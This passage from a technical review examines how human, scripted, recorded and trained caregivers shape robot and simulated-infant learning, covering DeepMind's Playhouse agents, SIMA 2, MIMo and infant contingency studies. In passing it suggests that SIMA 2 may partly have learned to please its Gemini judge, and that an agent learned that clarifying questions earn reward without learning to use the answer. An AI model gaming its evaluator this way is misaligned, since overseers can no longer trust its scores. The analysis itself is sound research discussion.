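| Touch recorded by the robot | 0.22 | 0.13 |

All four differences in ratings were statistically significant, but the difference in touch was not. According to the paper's abstract, people cared more for the needy robot, but the evidence is mixed. Visitors said they were more willing to help it, and in videos they less often handled it roughly or restrained it. The touch figure leaves out comfort given by showing a face, so it may underestimate the difference in care. People may also have liked the needy robot because it reacted quickly, whether or not it seemed to need them.

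Most visitors watched for ten or twenty seconds, patted the robot to see what would happen, and then showed it a toy. The experimenter noticed that men more often moved the robot to a new part of the mat, while women more often patted it. This difference may be chance because there were so few men, but habits like these would change what a robot sees and learns.

Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020) gave people more time in a later study based on the same model, *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*. They asked 26 people to look after iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, for two sessions of 12 minutes. The robot's comfort level rose when someone touched it or showed it their face, and fell otherwise. When it had been left alone long enough for the level to drop below 25 percent, it called for attention. When the level rose above 75 percent, it turned away for 20 seconds.

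In one session the robot adapted to its caregiver. At first it could be alone for a minute and a half before calling, but after two calls this rose to seven and a half minutes. In the other session its settings stayed fixed. For four minutes in the middle of each session, the caregivers also had to work on a number puzzle, which gave them a reason to neglect the robot.

The robot reached one of its limits 68 times, 66 of them because it got too little attention. Only two people never answered its calls. In the fixed sessions, people spent more time with the robot after the puzzle than during it, and Tanevska and colleagues suggest that they were making up for having ignored it. Most people did not notice that the robot adapted. Seventy-seven percent preferred the second session, whichever version came second, and some said they had learned how to interact with the robot better. A scripted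 caregiver with fixed habits doesn't improve with practice like this, so an experimenter who uses people has to track the caregiver's learning as well as the robot's.

Even these caregivers did not behave entirely naturally. In a pilot study, people who knew that the robot couldn't understand speech had not talked to it. Tanevska and colleagues therefore told the new participants that the robot liked hearing them talk. They also reassured participants that they had done nothing wrong if the robot lost interest, since this had worried some people in the pilot.

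People sometimes act as caregivers to a robot without being asked. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026) describes participants in a turn-taking game with a robot called Epi, which sometimes failed. One woman gently rolled the ball in the right direction without taking over, and mirrored the robot's facial expressions. Another participant helped despite visible discomfort, leaning back and forth and avoiding the robot's hand. These are individual cases, but they suggest that willing caregivers can behave very differently.

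In the closest recent experiment on learning, people had very little freedom over timing. In *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024) had 28 people care for a simulated version of Reachy, the robot that learns words for its needs. The robot said "bada", "paba" or "wada", and the person pressed a key to give it a teddy, a cookie or a drink. Each person completed four rounds of 25 exchanges, and the robot forgot everything between rounds.

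In two rounds, the robot made a different gesture for each need that the person satisfied. In the other two, it picked one of those gestures at random. The pairs learned significantly better with distinct gestures. They also did better when the robot tried a random word one time in ten instead of always using the word with the highest value, probably because this kept it from settling on a poor word too early.

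Distinct gestures probably help because of how human memory works. In every round, the person knew which object they had given and learned from a cheerful beep that it was right, so the distinct gesture added no information about what the robot had wanted. Heikkinen and colleagues cite a theory that a unique outcome for each correct answer helps people learn through a second route in the brain. A program with a perfect record of words, objects and beeps would gain nothing from the gestures, so an experimenter who tested the robot only with a scripted caregiver could easily conclude that the gestures didn't matter.

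## People operating avatars in a virtual playhouse

The visitors and volunteers who looked after Aibo and iCub each spent between 6 and 24 minutes with a robot. By contrast, between 2020 and 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, recorded about four years' worth of people playing together in a simulated house, and trained an agent on the recordings. Anyone who wanted people to raise an infant agent through avatars would face many of the same problems as DeepMind, although its agent was not an infant and nobody cared for it.

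### A setter and a solver

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group introduced the game in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020). Two people at computers each control a robot avatar in a home full of toys and furniture. The avatars can walk, look around, pick things up and exchange typed messages. One person, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. The group moved the game to a larger house, the Playhouse, for *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021).

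The researchers worried that people left to play freely would settle into a few favourite games and skip basics such as identifying objects. A full script would have prevented this, but it could not have covered the vague and inventive things people say to each other. As a compromise, they gave the setter a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", and the setter looked around and made up an instruction to fit. In 2020 they used 24 basic prompts and up to 10 modifiers, one of which told the setter to refer to objects by colour. That allows at most 264 combinations, but setters typed 320,144 distinct messages because the program rearranged the rooms for every episode and people phrased things differently. In some 2021 episodes, setters could also choose their own instructions.

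### Why nobody could program the reward

In the ten-cell world of Zhou and colleagues, a few lines of code can calculate the infant's reward. In the Playhouse, even "lift the duck" is hard to score, because the programmer has to decide how high counts as lifted and whether the same height would do for a table. If the setter asks about a colour, "blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" may all be right. DeepMind wrote scoring rules for six simple tasks and used the rules only for testing. When the team later corrected its rule for scoring counting questions, scores changed by up to 30 percent.

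People also accept misunderstandings that a fixed rule would count as failures. One setter looked at a toy aeroplane and asked the solver to lift the object next to the magenta table. The solver instead lifted a blue keyboard that was there, and the episode counted as a success.

Human judgements of an untrained agent's attempts would carry almost no information, because the agent nearly always fails. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the information in a verdict is at most 0.008 by the formula for H(q) given earlier, compared with 0.69 when half the attempts succeed. DeepMind therefore had its agent copy people first and left human feedback for later.

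An infant agent with innate drives, which the Playhouse agent lacked, partly avoids this difficulty. It can cry from the start, and its hunger falls when someone feeds it, whether or not it understands anything.

### Three years of play

| | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes | 610,608 | 310,075 |
| Length of an episode | Up to 2 minutes, 55 seconds on average | 5 minutes |
| Total play | About 9,300 hours | About 25,800 hours |
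| Distinct instructions and questions | 320,144 | 778,808 |

The 2021 recordings amount to 2.94 years of continuous play. Every episode needed two people, so the recordings took about 51,700 person-hours, or 26 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This excludes the time people spent learning the controls and testing the finished agents.

The 2020 paper gives the total length of its recordings as about two years and compares this to the time a child takes to speak fluently. Its episodes add up to only 1.06 years, so the figure probably counts each player's time separately. The comparison also makes the agent's upbringing seem more like a child's than it was, because a child takes part in many of the conversations it learns from, while this agent learned mostly from conversations between other people.

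In 2021, participants were idle for an average of 69% of the time, which leaves about 8,000 hours of activity. Setters gave about four instructions per episode, and each took an average of 39 seconds to play out, so they filled about half of the five minutes. The solver presumably spent much of the rest waiting for the setter to think of the next instruction.

### Copying the solver

The main training method was behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns to predict what a person did next. In 2021 DeepMind used only the solvers' side of the recordings. The agent adjusts its network to reduce this loss:

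L(θ) = −(1/B) Σₙ Σₜ ln π_θ(aₙ,ₜ | oₙ,≤ₜ)

Here B is the number of recordings in a batch, aₙ,ₜ is what the solver in recording n did at step t, and oₙ,≤ₜ is everything the solver had seen and read up to then. The policy π_θ gives the probability of each action, and θ is the network's adjustable parameters. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the agent gave the solver's actual action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01.

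The formula comes from trying to make the distribution of the agent's behaviour as close as possible to that of human behaviour. The probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of the person's actions and of the house's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The part that describes the house doesn't depend on θ, so leaving it out doesn't change which θ is best.

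The loss weights every step equally, which is a problem when most steps are routine. In a made-up recording with 99 routine steps and one step in which the solver grasps a toy, an agent that gives each routine step a probability of 0.95 and the grasp 0.01 has a total loss of 9.7. An agent that gives every step 0.9 has a loss of 10.5. The first agent has the better score but will hardly ever pick up the toy. Similarly, in the 2020 experiments, the agents that carried out tasks best were worse at predicting human actions than agents trained only to copy.

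DeepMind added a second task to help the agent connect words with what it saw. A classifier receives an image and an instruction, and estimates the probability D that they come from the same recording:

L_match = −(1/B) Σ [ln D(image, its own instruction) + ln(1 − D(image, another recording's instruction))]

When the instruction is to lift a red robot, something red will probably soon be in the middle of the solver's view. To tell real pairs of instructions and views from false ones, the network has to learn what the words refer to. In 2021 this task slowed training by less than 1 percent, and removing it made the agent worse.

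### Practising with a copy of itself

An agent trained only by copying people has never practiced recovering from its own mistakes. If it bumps into a shelf that no human solver bumped into, it has no example to follow, and one error leads to others. In theory, the total error can grow with the square of the episode's length.

In 2020, DeepMind therefore let the agent practise. The same network learned both roles and acted as setter whenever it received a prompt. One copy explored the room and made up an instruction, and another copy tried to carry it out. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish recordings of people from recordings of the agent. The solver's reward was

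r = −ln(1 − D)

where D is now the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behaviour was human. The reward is 0.69 at a D of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9. The instruction mattered as well as the movements: when researchers kept a successful recording but changed the colour of the robot in the instruction, the reward mostly disappeared.

At first the learned setter asked for impossible things. In half of the practice episodes, DeepMind instead recreated the room from a recording and replayed the human setter's movements and messages, while the agent chose its own actions.

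Raters watched the resulting solvers deal with replayed human setters and judged whether they had succeeded.

| Training | Success as solver |
| --- | --- |
| Copying alone | 20% |
| With extra tasks linking words to images | 37% |
| With practice against the learned setter | 47% |
| With replayed human setters as well | 57% |

When the agent played both the setter, which makes requests, and the solver, which carries them out, raters judged both sides successful in 40 percent of episodes. But the setter's success depended almost entirely on its first message, so researchers tested it separately with a solver that did nothing. The result shows that a program can learn to make reasonable requests, but not that it can respond to what its partner does, which is most of a caregiver's job.

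### Success with live people

| | Success with live setters | Who judged | Human solvers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 59% | Raters, from recordings | Above 90% |
| 2021 | Over 70%, or 75% | The setter, after the exchange | About 95%, by implication |
| 2022 | 89% | The setter, after the exchange | About 96%, by implication |

The abstract of the 2021 paper gives a success rate of 75 percent, but the results section gives over 70 percent, which it describes as 75 percent of what people achieved. The abstract may have quoted the relative figure.

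The rows are not strictly comparable, because the house, the episode length, the judges and the setters' behaviour all changed. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) reports that people tend to give less competent agents somewhat easier instructions, which biases a test in favour of weaker agents. The Playhouse setters apparently did this without being told to, but the caregivers of Nagai and colleagues did the same thing on purpose when they started out lenient.

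The trained agent could also pick up new words quickly. It learned to deal with a drum, an object it had never seen, from fewer than 12 hours of new human play, and to clear a table or shelf from about an hour. It trained on recordings of this play mixed with the old ones, and nobody taught it words in conversation.

### Tests that hand over halfway

A live test took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of a setter's time. To save some of that time, DeepMind built the Standardised Test Suite from 160 recorded situations. The program replays a recording and forces the agent to repeat the original solver's actions up to a chosen point, such as just after the setter gives an instruction. The agent then acts on its own. It makes ten attempts at each situation, and raters mark each attempt as a success or a failure.

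This method takes less than a sixth of the human hours that live testing does and ranks agents in much the same order. It also gives every agent the same instructions, so nobody can give a weaker agent easier ones. The raters reached almost 90 percent balanced accuracy on a set of reference episodes.

### Marks for progress

By 2022 the agent succeeded often enough for human judgement to be informative. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the solver got closer to its goal or further from it. They made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. Whole episodes would have been difficult to compare, since they could involve different rooms and requests.

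DeepMind trained a reward model to predict these marks. It gives each moment a rating U, based on everything that has happened so far. If the raters made only positive marks between an earlier and a later moment, training pushes the later rating above the earlier one; if they made only negative marks, it does the reverse. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the rating:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

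Before discounting, these rewards add up over an episode to the final rating minus the first one. An agent that picks up the right toy and then drops it gains nothing overall if the rating returns to its earlier value.

The agent practised mainly with replays of human setters, which could not react to it. If the setter asked for a ball and the solver asked "The white or the red one?", raters were instructed to mark the question positively. But a replayed setter could not answer, so the agent could learn that such questions are good without learning to use the reply. This may be one reason its movements improved more than its speech.

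The success rate with live people rose to 89 percent. Agents trained on the six programmed scoring rules did well on those six tasks but poorly on requests from people, which supports DeepMind's decision to avoid programmed rewards.

The team also tried replacing the replayed setters with learned ones, which it trained to imitate people and then froze while the solver practised. Solvers trained this way did as well as the others in live tests and on easy recorded situations, but worse on hard ones. The learned setters may have made too few unusual requests. A frozen setter also can't become more demanding as its partner improves, unless it already learned to do so from the recordings.

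### Gemini as setter and judge

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that plays 3D games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is built on a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. The Playhouse is one of its training worlds. Most of its training data still comes from human play, including some by setters and solvers. These setters have no avatar and can only watch the game and give instructions.

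Once the agent has learned from people, Gemini can take over both the setter's jobs. One copy looks at the game and suggests tasks the agent can probably manage. It can change the task as the agent plays and use earlier results to choose skills that need work. A second copy scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores matched people's preferences on a small set of recordings. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) says that SIMA 2 can learn new games this way without further human data.

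The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed list of tasks. After several rounds it passed them all and scored higher on average than experienced human players. However, the same kind of Gemini judge gave both the training scores and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do what that judge scores highly.

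In a more convincing experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks. When researchers afterwards told the agent what to do, it got much further in the game than before and built a shelter within an hour. Practice in city scenes from Genie 3, a program that generates interactive worlds, also raised scores on most tasks in natural landscapes.

It is still uncertain how far to trust a model as a judge. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) compared judges for robots that train on their own experience. The judge's verdicts determine whether to keep each newly trained version. Four vision-language models and a robot reward model each agreed with a true check of success on that decision in 24 to 27 of 38 cases, while the training loop's own classifier agreed in 35. But in one round the classifier accepted all 36 of the robot's failures, and the other five judges accepted none. When one of the vision-language models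 made the decisions, it kept no worse versions but discarded some real improvements. These models are fairly small, and Gemini may well be a better judge.

Google DeepMind doesn't seem to have published a successor to SIMA 2. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a review from November 2026, still uses SIMA 2 as an example of an agent that follows instructions across 3D games. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a new world generator with sound and natural human motion. The generator could give an infant agent a more realistic home, but it doesn't supply a new setter or judge.

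### From giving instructions to giving care

In the Playhouse, the person asks for things and the agent fetches them. These roles are reversed with a baby and its parent, and with Reachy and its caregiver, where the baby or robot makes the requests and the caregiver responds. The Playhouse agent learned by copying people who were carrying out someone else's requests, so it learned something closer to a caregiver's role than an infant's. A solver trained this way might therefore serve as a passable virtual mother for a simulated infant.

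The agent also had no needs for a caregiver to meet. It had no hunger or distress that grew while the setter was slow to respond, and the reward model rated progress towards the setter's goals. Each episode with a partner lasted a few minutes and changed nothing in the agent's network unless researchers later used the recording for training, pooled with hundreds of thousands of others. The agent could not learn that one person was kinder or more reliable than another, so these studies contain no evidence about attachment or the effects of a caregiver's habits.

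To adapt the method to caregiving, researchers would first have to reverse the roles so that the person plays the caregiver. The infant agent would need drives, signals such as crying and reaching, and rewards that depend on whether its needs are met. It would also have to keep learning across sessions, meet the same person repeatedly, and tell that person from others by face, voice or name.

Prompts like those that asked setters to have something lifted would also work well for caregivers. Researchers could tell a caregiver to finish a puzzle before answering any cry, or to answer at once but never start a game. They could assign these prompts at random, which they can't do with real parents, and the caregivers would still choose their own words and gestures. If two people with different prompts looked after the same infant, researchers could see whether it came to prefer one of them.

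Time would be the main obstacle. Each infant in Doyle's two-ball room trained for the equivalent of about 556 hours. At that rate, the 51,700 person-hours behind the 2021 recordings would be enough to raise about 93 infants. An infant that started by copying people would learn faster, but it would be copying competent adults who already know how others respond to a request, so it would skip much of what an attachment experiment is meant to observe.

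Gemini could save human time, and the way it chooses tasks just within the agent's ability resembles good teaching. But the SIMA 2 scoring instructions penalize unnecessary actions, and most of what a child does in play would count as unnecessary. A designer who wanted Gemini to act as a parent should probably give it an avatar, have it respond to the infant's signals, and base the reward on the infant's own needs.

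## Recorded care replayed to a simulated infant

Another way to save human time is to record care once and replay it to as many infant agents as needed, much as DeepMind tested its agents against recorded setters. Vaculinova and Hoffmann did this for MIMo, the Multi-Modal Infant Model, a baby simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. MIMo has a camera in each eye and senses its balance and the position of its limbs. In its newborn size, it also has about 3,000 touch sensors, most densely packed on the hands and feet. Vaculinova and Hoffmann added a mother to hold MIMo, which previously had no one to do so.

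### From a motion-capture suit to a touch on the skin

The simulated mother is a jointed body of capsules and other simple rigid shapes. Her default proportions come from the median woman in a 2012 survey of US Army personnel, and a user can resize her to fit the person whose movements she will copy. Her recorded movements come from an actor in a suit with 43 markers, who held and stroked a newborn-sized doll while infrared cameras tracked the markers. Vaculinova and Hoffmann cleaned up the tracks and linked them to the matching parts of the simulated mother so that she repeats the actor's movements.

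The doll had only three markers, all on its head, so the simulated infant's weight and the mother's arms determine the rest of its posture. This makes the posture less accurate but keeps the forces on the infant's body physically consistent, and the team wanted to measure those forces.

At each step, MuJoCo lists which bodies are in contact. The new software labels every touch on the infant as coming from the caregiver, the infant itself or the environment, and assigns it to one of 50 body regions. The labels matter because people process a touch differently depending on whether it comes from themselves, another person or an object. A pressure mat cannot identify the source of a touch, and a camera cannot record touches hidden by the mother's arms.

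The team recorded eight scenes of up to 40 seconds each. The actor holds the doll close and sways in two, lifts it to her chest in one, has it on her shoulder in two, and strokes its back in two. In the last, she holds it away from her, face to face, so that her head and upper body stay in the infant's view. If the longest recording, which has 4,000 frames, lasts the full 40 seconds, the eight scenes total less than four minutes.

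### A test with paint

To check the simulated touches, Vaculinova and Hoffmann covered the actor's upper body in wet paint and had her hold the doll in three still poses. They compared photographs of the paint left on the doll with the touches in the simulation. The simulation detected most of the painted areas, though sometimes slightly out of place. The paper gives no percentage, and the still poses could not test whether the simulation gets the timing or force of a stroke right.

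The simulation did worst on the head, because it represents the head as a sphere, which touches an arm at a single point, and because the markers kept the doll's head from settling into the actor's arms. This is awkward, since the paper gives contact with the back of the head as an example of what simulation can show and video cannot.

A second comparison used earlier video counts of how often real babies lying on their backs touched themselves with their hands. The simulated infant's hands touched its body at a broadly similar rate. But real babies touch themselves to explore, while the simulated infant's hands touched whatever the mother's hold pressed them against. The overall rate alone could therefore make the simulated infant seem more realistic than it was.

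### The same hold for a bigger baby

Replay repeats recorded human movement exactly, and each further use takes only computing time. A researcher can therefore change one thing about the infant while keeping the caregiver's movements the same. Vaculinova and Hoffmann replayed all eight scenes with a newborn body and a two-month-old one. The mother touched the older infant more on the torso and, in several holds, less on the legs, because the larger body did not nestle into her arms in the same way.

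This cleanly measures the effect of body size. It is less informative about what two-month-olds experience, because the recorded mother holds every infant as if it were the doll, whereas a real mother would shift her grip as her baby grew.

The recordings are also short for training. An infant that trained on them for 556 hours, as long as the infants in Doyle's two-ball room did, would go through the whole set about 9,000 times. A curious infant would presumably learn to predict every stroke and lose interest.

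The larger loss is that the mother cannot respond to the infant. This makes little difference in the published scenes, because the infant does nothing for her to respond to. An active infant might be able to tell that its caregiver was a recording, and experiments with human babies give some indication of how difficult that is.

### Babies who saw a recording of their mother

In the 1980s, the psychologists Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had mothers and babies interact over live video. They then showed each baby a recording of its mother from a few minutes earlier. The recorded mother smiled and talked as warmly as before, but her timing no longer fitted what the baby was doing. This is a subtler test than the still-face experiment, in which the blank face itself might upset the baby.

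*Neonates’ responses to repeated exposure to a still face* recounts that the replay upset babies aged 6 to 12 weeks. But Murray and Trevarthen had tested only a few babies, and in 1998 Philippe Rochat, Ulric Neisser and Viorica Marian reported failing to reproduce the effect in two-month-olds. A baby that has spent several minutes in front of a screen may also become fussy for reasons unrelated to timing.

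A year later, *Expectancies for social contingency in 2‐month‐olds* (Nadel, Carchon and colleagues, 1999) reported a version that switched from live to replay and back without a break. The two-month-olds did react to the replay. Because the switch was seamless, an interruption can't have caused the reaction. The return to live contact also helps to rule out tiredness, since a tired baby would be unlikely to recover.

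*Behavioral responses to in and out of phase communication*, by Stormark and Braarud, added a useful variation with babies aged two to three months. In one of its two replays, the baby saw its mother live while the mother watched a recording of the baby.

| Sequence | The baby sees | The mother sees | Where the baby looks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live (three times) | Mother, live | Baby, live | At her face longer than at everything else combined |
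| First replay | Mother, recorded | Baby, live | At her face about as much as elsewhere |
| Second replay | Mother, live | Baby, recorded | At her face about as much as elsewhere |

The second replay shows that a live picture of the mother is not enough. The mothers were trying to respond, but to things their babies had done earlier. They also looked at their screens slightly less than usual, so the babies may have been reacting partly to that. Each replay came between two live sequences, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

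Two-month-olds may find it easier to tell live from replayed video when the timing of the live video is perfect. In *Facing the perfect contingency*, Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues (2007) showed fourteen 9-week-olds their own image, either live or replayed, and found that the babies responded differently to the two. A baby's live image moves whenever the baby does, whereas a mother responds only some of the time and after a delay.

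The review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* concludes that babies react to a replay of their mother by four months, and earlier in some studies. That is probably the safest reading of the conflicting results at two months.

Older babies also learn less from care that does not respond to them. The same review describes an experiment in which mothers of nine-month-olds answered their babbling with either drawn-out vowels or syllables such as "ba". Babies who heard these answers in time with their babbling began to produce more of the same kind of sound, but babies who heard recorded answers out of step with it did not. In another experiment, nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes attended 12 sessions in Mandarin. Those who had a live speaker kept their ability to hear Mandarin speech sounds, while those who got the same speakers on video or audio recordings lost it, as did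 babies with no Mandarin. Recordings differ from a live speaker in more ways than timing, so the babbling experiment is better evidence about contingency.

### Calling out and waiting

All the live conditions with mothers needed a person to respond. *A Non-Humanoid Robot in the “Uncanny Valley”* lists this as a limitation of the video method, since it makes the effect of contingency hard to separate from the effects of a human partner. In 1986 Javier Movellan and John Watson avoided the problem by seating ten-month-olds in front of a robot with a box for a head. The robot answered some babies' sounds. The others, a yoked control group, each got a recording of the robot's behaviour from another baby's session. Babies with the responsive robot vocalised five times as much.

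One infant, called Baby-9, made seven sounds in 43 seconds and fell silent after each, as if waiting for an answer. Most people who watch the video think he worked out in that time that the robot was responding. In *Detecting contingencies*, Butko and Movellan (2010) asked whether the timing of his sounds was a good way to find this out.

Their simulated infant can do only two things at each step of 0.8 seconds, make a sound or stay silent, and a microphone tells it only whether there is sound. Its experience falls into three kinds of period:

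- Just after it calls, it hears itself, which tells it nothing about anyone else.
- From 0.8 to 2.4 seconds after the call, a responsive caregiver would be likely to answer.
- At other times, any sound is background noise.

The researchers took the middle period from four people, aged 4 to 35, who talked to a robot as if it were a baby. If nobody is responding, sound should be equally common in the second and third periods. The infant must decide whether the two rates differ, without knowing either beforehand.

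Its reward is certainty. At each step it receives

r = −H(S)

where S is whether a responsive caregiver is present, and H is the same measure of uncertainty that appeared in the model by Cittern and colleagues, applied here to the infant's belief about S. The reward is highest when the infant is sure, and it makes no difference which answer the infant is sure of.

Butko and Movellan computed the best possible policy and found that a simple rule matched it in 98.5 percent of cases. Under this rule, the infant waits until the time for an answer has passed, then calls again only if its uncertainty about the rate of answers, adjusted for how often it has listened, is more than nine times its uncertainty about the background. Each call uses up several steps, during which the infant learns nothing about the background. An infant that looked only one step ahead would never call, because the first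 thing it would hear is its own call.

With a caregiver who answered every call, the simulated infant called six times in 43 seconds, at an average interval of 5.92 seconds, compared with 5.83 for Baby-9. Nobody had programmed the pauses, and the researchers had set the timing from the replies of the four people who talked to the robot, not from Baby-9. The match is striking, but it involves only one baby, whom the researchers chose because his behaviour was so clear. In *An Infomax Controller for Real Time Detection of Social Contingency*, Movellan supports the match with a statistical test that found no significant difference, but a test on eleven intervals would detect only a large one.

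The policy can also be learned. Butko and Movellan estimated that a baby makes about 60,000 sounds in its first ten months. With that many sounds, a reinforcement learner that planned about 10 seconds ahead learned to perform 99.5 percent as well as the best policy. Planning 16 seconds ahead required about 700,000 sounds. Answering 60,000 calls at Baby-9's pace would take a person roughly 100 hours, so using a simulated caregiver at this stage saved a lot of time.

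The researchers also ran the computed policy on a small humanoid robot. In a fairly noisy office, the robot could detect within three or four calls whether someone was responding.

### How many answers are enough

Here is a simplified version with made-up rates that the infant already knows. A responsive caregiver makes a sound in 80 percent of the answering periods. When nobody is responding, background noise fills 20 percent of them. Bayes' rule says how much each call should change the infant's belief:

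new odds = old odds × P(what it heard, if someone is responding) / P(what it heard, if nobody is)

A sound multiplies the odds that someone is responding by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Butko and Movellan's infant started with a belief of only 1 percent that anyone was responding, or odds of 1 to 99. Four sounds in a row raise the odds to 256 to 99, or about 72 percent. In a noisier room, where background sound fills half of the periods, a sound multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

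| Answers in a row | Belief in a quiet room (20% noise) | Belief in a noisy room (50% noise) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 72% | 6% |
| 6 | 98% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

The caregiver also misses one call in five. Allowing for that, the infant needs about 5 or 6 calls on average to reach even odds in the quiet room and about 24 in the noisy one.

Suppose the caregiver is a recording that makes a sound in 20 percent of the periods. An infant that started with even odds that someone was responding, and heard a sound after two of its ten calls, would multiply those odds by 4² × (1/4)⁸, or 1/4,096. The infant would then be almost certain that nobody was responding.

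An infant that has to learn the rates needs more evidence. Let a and b be the numbers of answering periods with and without sound, and c and d the same for background periods. If all rates are equally likely at first, Butko and Movellan's formula for the factor that multiplies the odds becomes

L = [a! b! / (a + b + 1)!] × [c! d! / (c + d + 1)!] × (a + b + c + d + 1)! / [(a + c)! (b + d)!]

With four answers to four calls and sound in two of ten background periods, L is 18.2, and the infant's belief rises from 1 percent to about 16 percent. If it had known the rates, its odds would have been multiplied by 256. If it had called four times and heard four answers but never listened to the background, L would be exactly 1 and it would have learned nothing. L would also be 1 if it had only listened and never called.

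The rates may help explain why two-month-olds gave such mixed results. Murray, De Pascalis and colleagues filmed mothers who responded to only 20 to 33 percent of what their babies did. Suppose a mother answers 30 percent of her baby's sounds, and a recording of her seems to answer 10 percent by chance. A baby that starts out treating live and recorded as equally likely would need about 25 sounds to become 95 percent sure that it was watching a recording. That takes almost two and a half minutes at Baby-9's pace, and longer if the baby has just seen its mother live and expects her to still be live. Babies can also use smiles, gaze and movement, so they may notice sooner, but a short replay could easily end before they do.

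The model treats the caregiver's presence as fixed, so it was not built for one who stops responding. It also doesn't explain why replay upsets babies. Its simulated infant would be equally satisfied to learn that its mother was a recording or that she was there. To prefer a live mother, it would need a drive that rewards getting a response.

### What MIMo could find out

In the published scenes, MIMo could not detect that its mother is a recording, because it takes no deliberate actions and so makes no calls of its own to compare with the background.

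Vaculinova and Hoffmann suggest that future simulated infants could move and react. If such an infant pushed against its mother's arm, it would feel the arm push back, because the simulator calculates contact forces as it runs. But she would keep swaying if it cried, and she wouldn't tighten her grip if it squirmed. An infant that learned from both experiences might come to treat her as a moving object rather than a person.

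A simulated infant doesn't need a mother who responds to learn what an embrace feels like or where a face usually appears. But a recorded mother can't teach it that crying brings help, and if it keeps crying, it may learn that crying is useless. Researchers could reduce this risk by training the infant's senses on recordings first and adding the ability to cry later, with a caregiver who responds.

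A designer can also combine recorded movement with a responsive script, as in SEDRo. For MIMo, a program could start a recorded stroking scene when the infant cries, ideally within the 0.8 to 2.4 seconds that people take to answer. The scenes would have to be much shorter than 40 seconds, since the mother cannot respond again until a scene ends.

With such a program, exact repetition would become an advantage because it would allow a proper yoked control. The recorded mother would make identical movements for both infants, whereas a live mother would react to the yoked infant and so could not give it the same care as the first. The infants might still feel the movements differently if they were lying in different positions.

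## Caregivers that are themselves trained

A trained caregiver can learn responses that no programmer thought of, but it will do whatever its training favoured, which may not be what an infant needs. DeepMind's setters were also trained partners, but they gave instructions rather than care.

### A reward learned from parents' replies

Parents seldom correct a young child's grammar directly, but they say "huh?" or "what?" when they haven't understood. In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Mitja Nikolaus and Abdellah Fourtassi asked whether a learner could improve its grammar from these requests for clarification. They trained language models on speech addressed to children, and a reward model to score utterances by a caregiver's likely response. They then used the scores to tune the language models by reinforcement learning. The tuned models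 produced more grammatical utterances than models trained only on the speech, but did no better on difficult tests of grammatical knowledge.

*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) extended the method to four kinds of reply. The learner is a small language model of the same type as GPT-2. It first learned from 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of caregiver speech from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. It then produced its own utterances, and a reward model scored each one.

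For each kind of reply, the researchers automatically scored the caregivers' real responses in the transcripts and trained a reward model to predict the score from the child's utterance alone, without the preceding conversation. The model, which acts as the caregiver, was therefore trained to predict how a typical parent would respond. If half the parents in the transcripts answered an utterance warmly (a score of 1) and half answered it neutrally (0), a prediction of 0.5 would minimise the squared error. Because this training averages out the differences between parents, it cannot give a learner a cold or erratic caregiver. The learner receives only the predicted score, not a reply.

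The researchers produced nine tuned models for each combination of reward and amount of speech, pairing each of three random seeds for the first stage of training with each of three for the tuning. They sampled up to 10,000 utterances from each model with each of three further seeds, and used a classifier designed for conversations with children to judge whether the utterances were grammatical. Results after only 100,000 words were too noisy to rely on. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that an utterance is grammatical, compared with untuned models.

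| Kind of reply | What earns a high score | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural alignment | The parent reuses the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Communicative feedback | The parent shows understanding | +3.3 | +2.4 (not significant) |
| – clarification requests only | The parent does not ask "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| – acknowledgements only | The parent says "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
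| Affective feedback | The parent sounds warm or approving | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | The reply is close in meaning to what the child said | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The measure of structural alignment suggests why it helped most. A program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, then compares the pairs of neighbouring labels in the two utterances:

alignment = number of different pairs found in both / number of different pairs in whichever utterance has more

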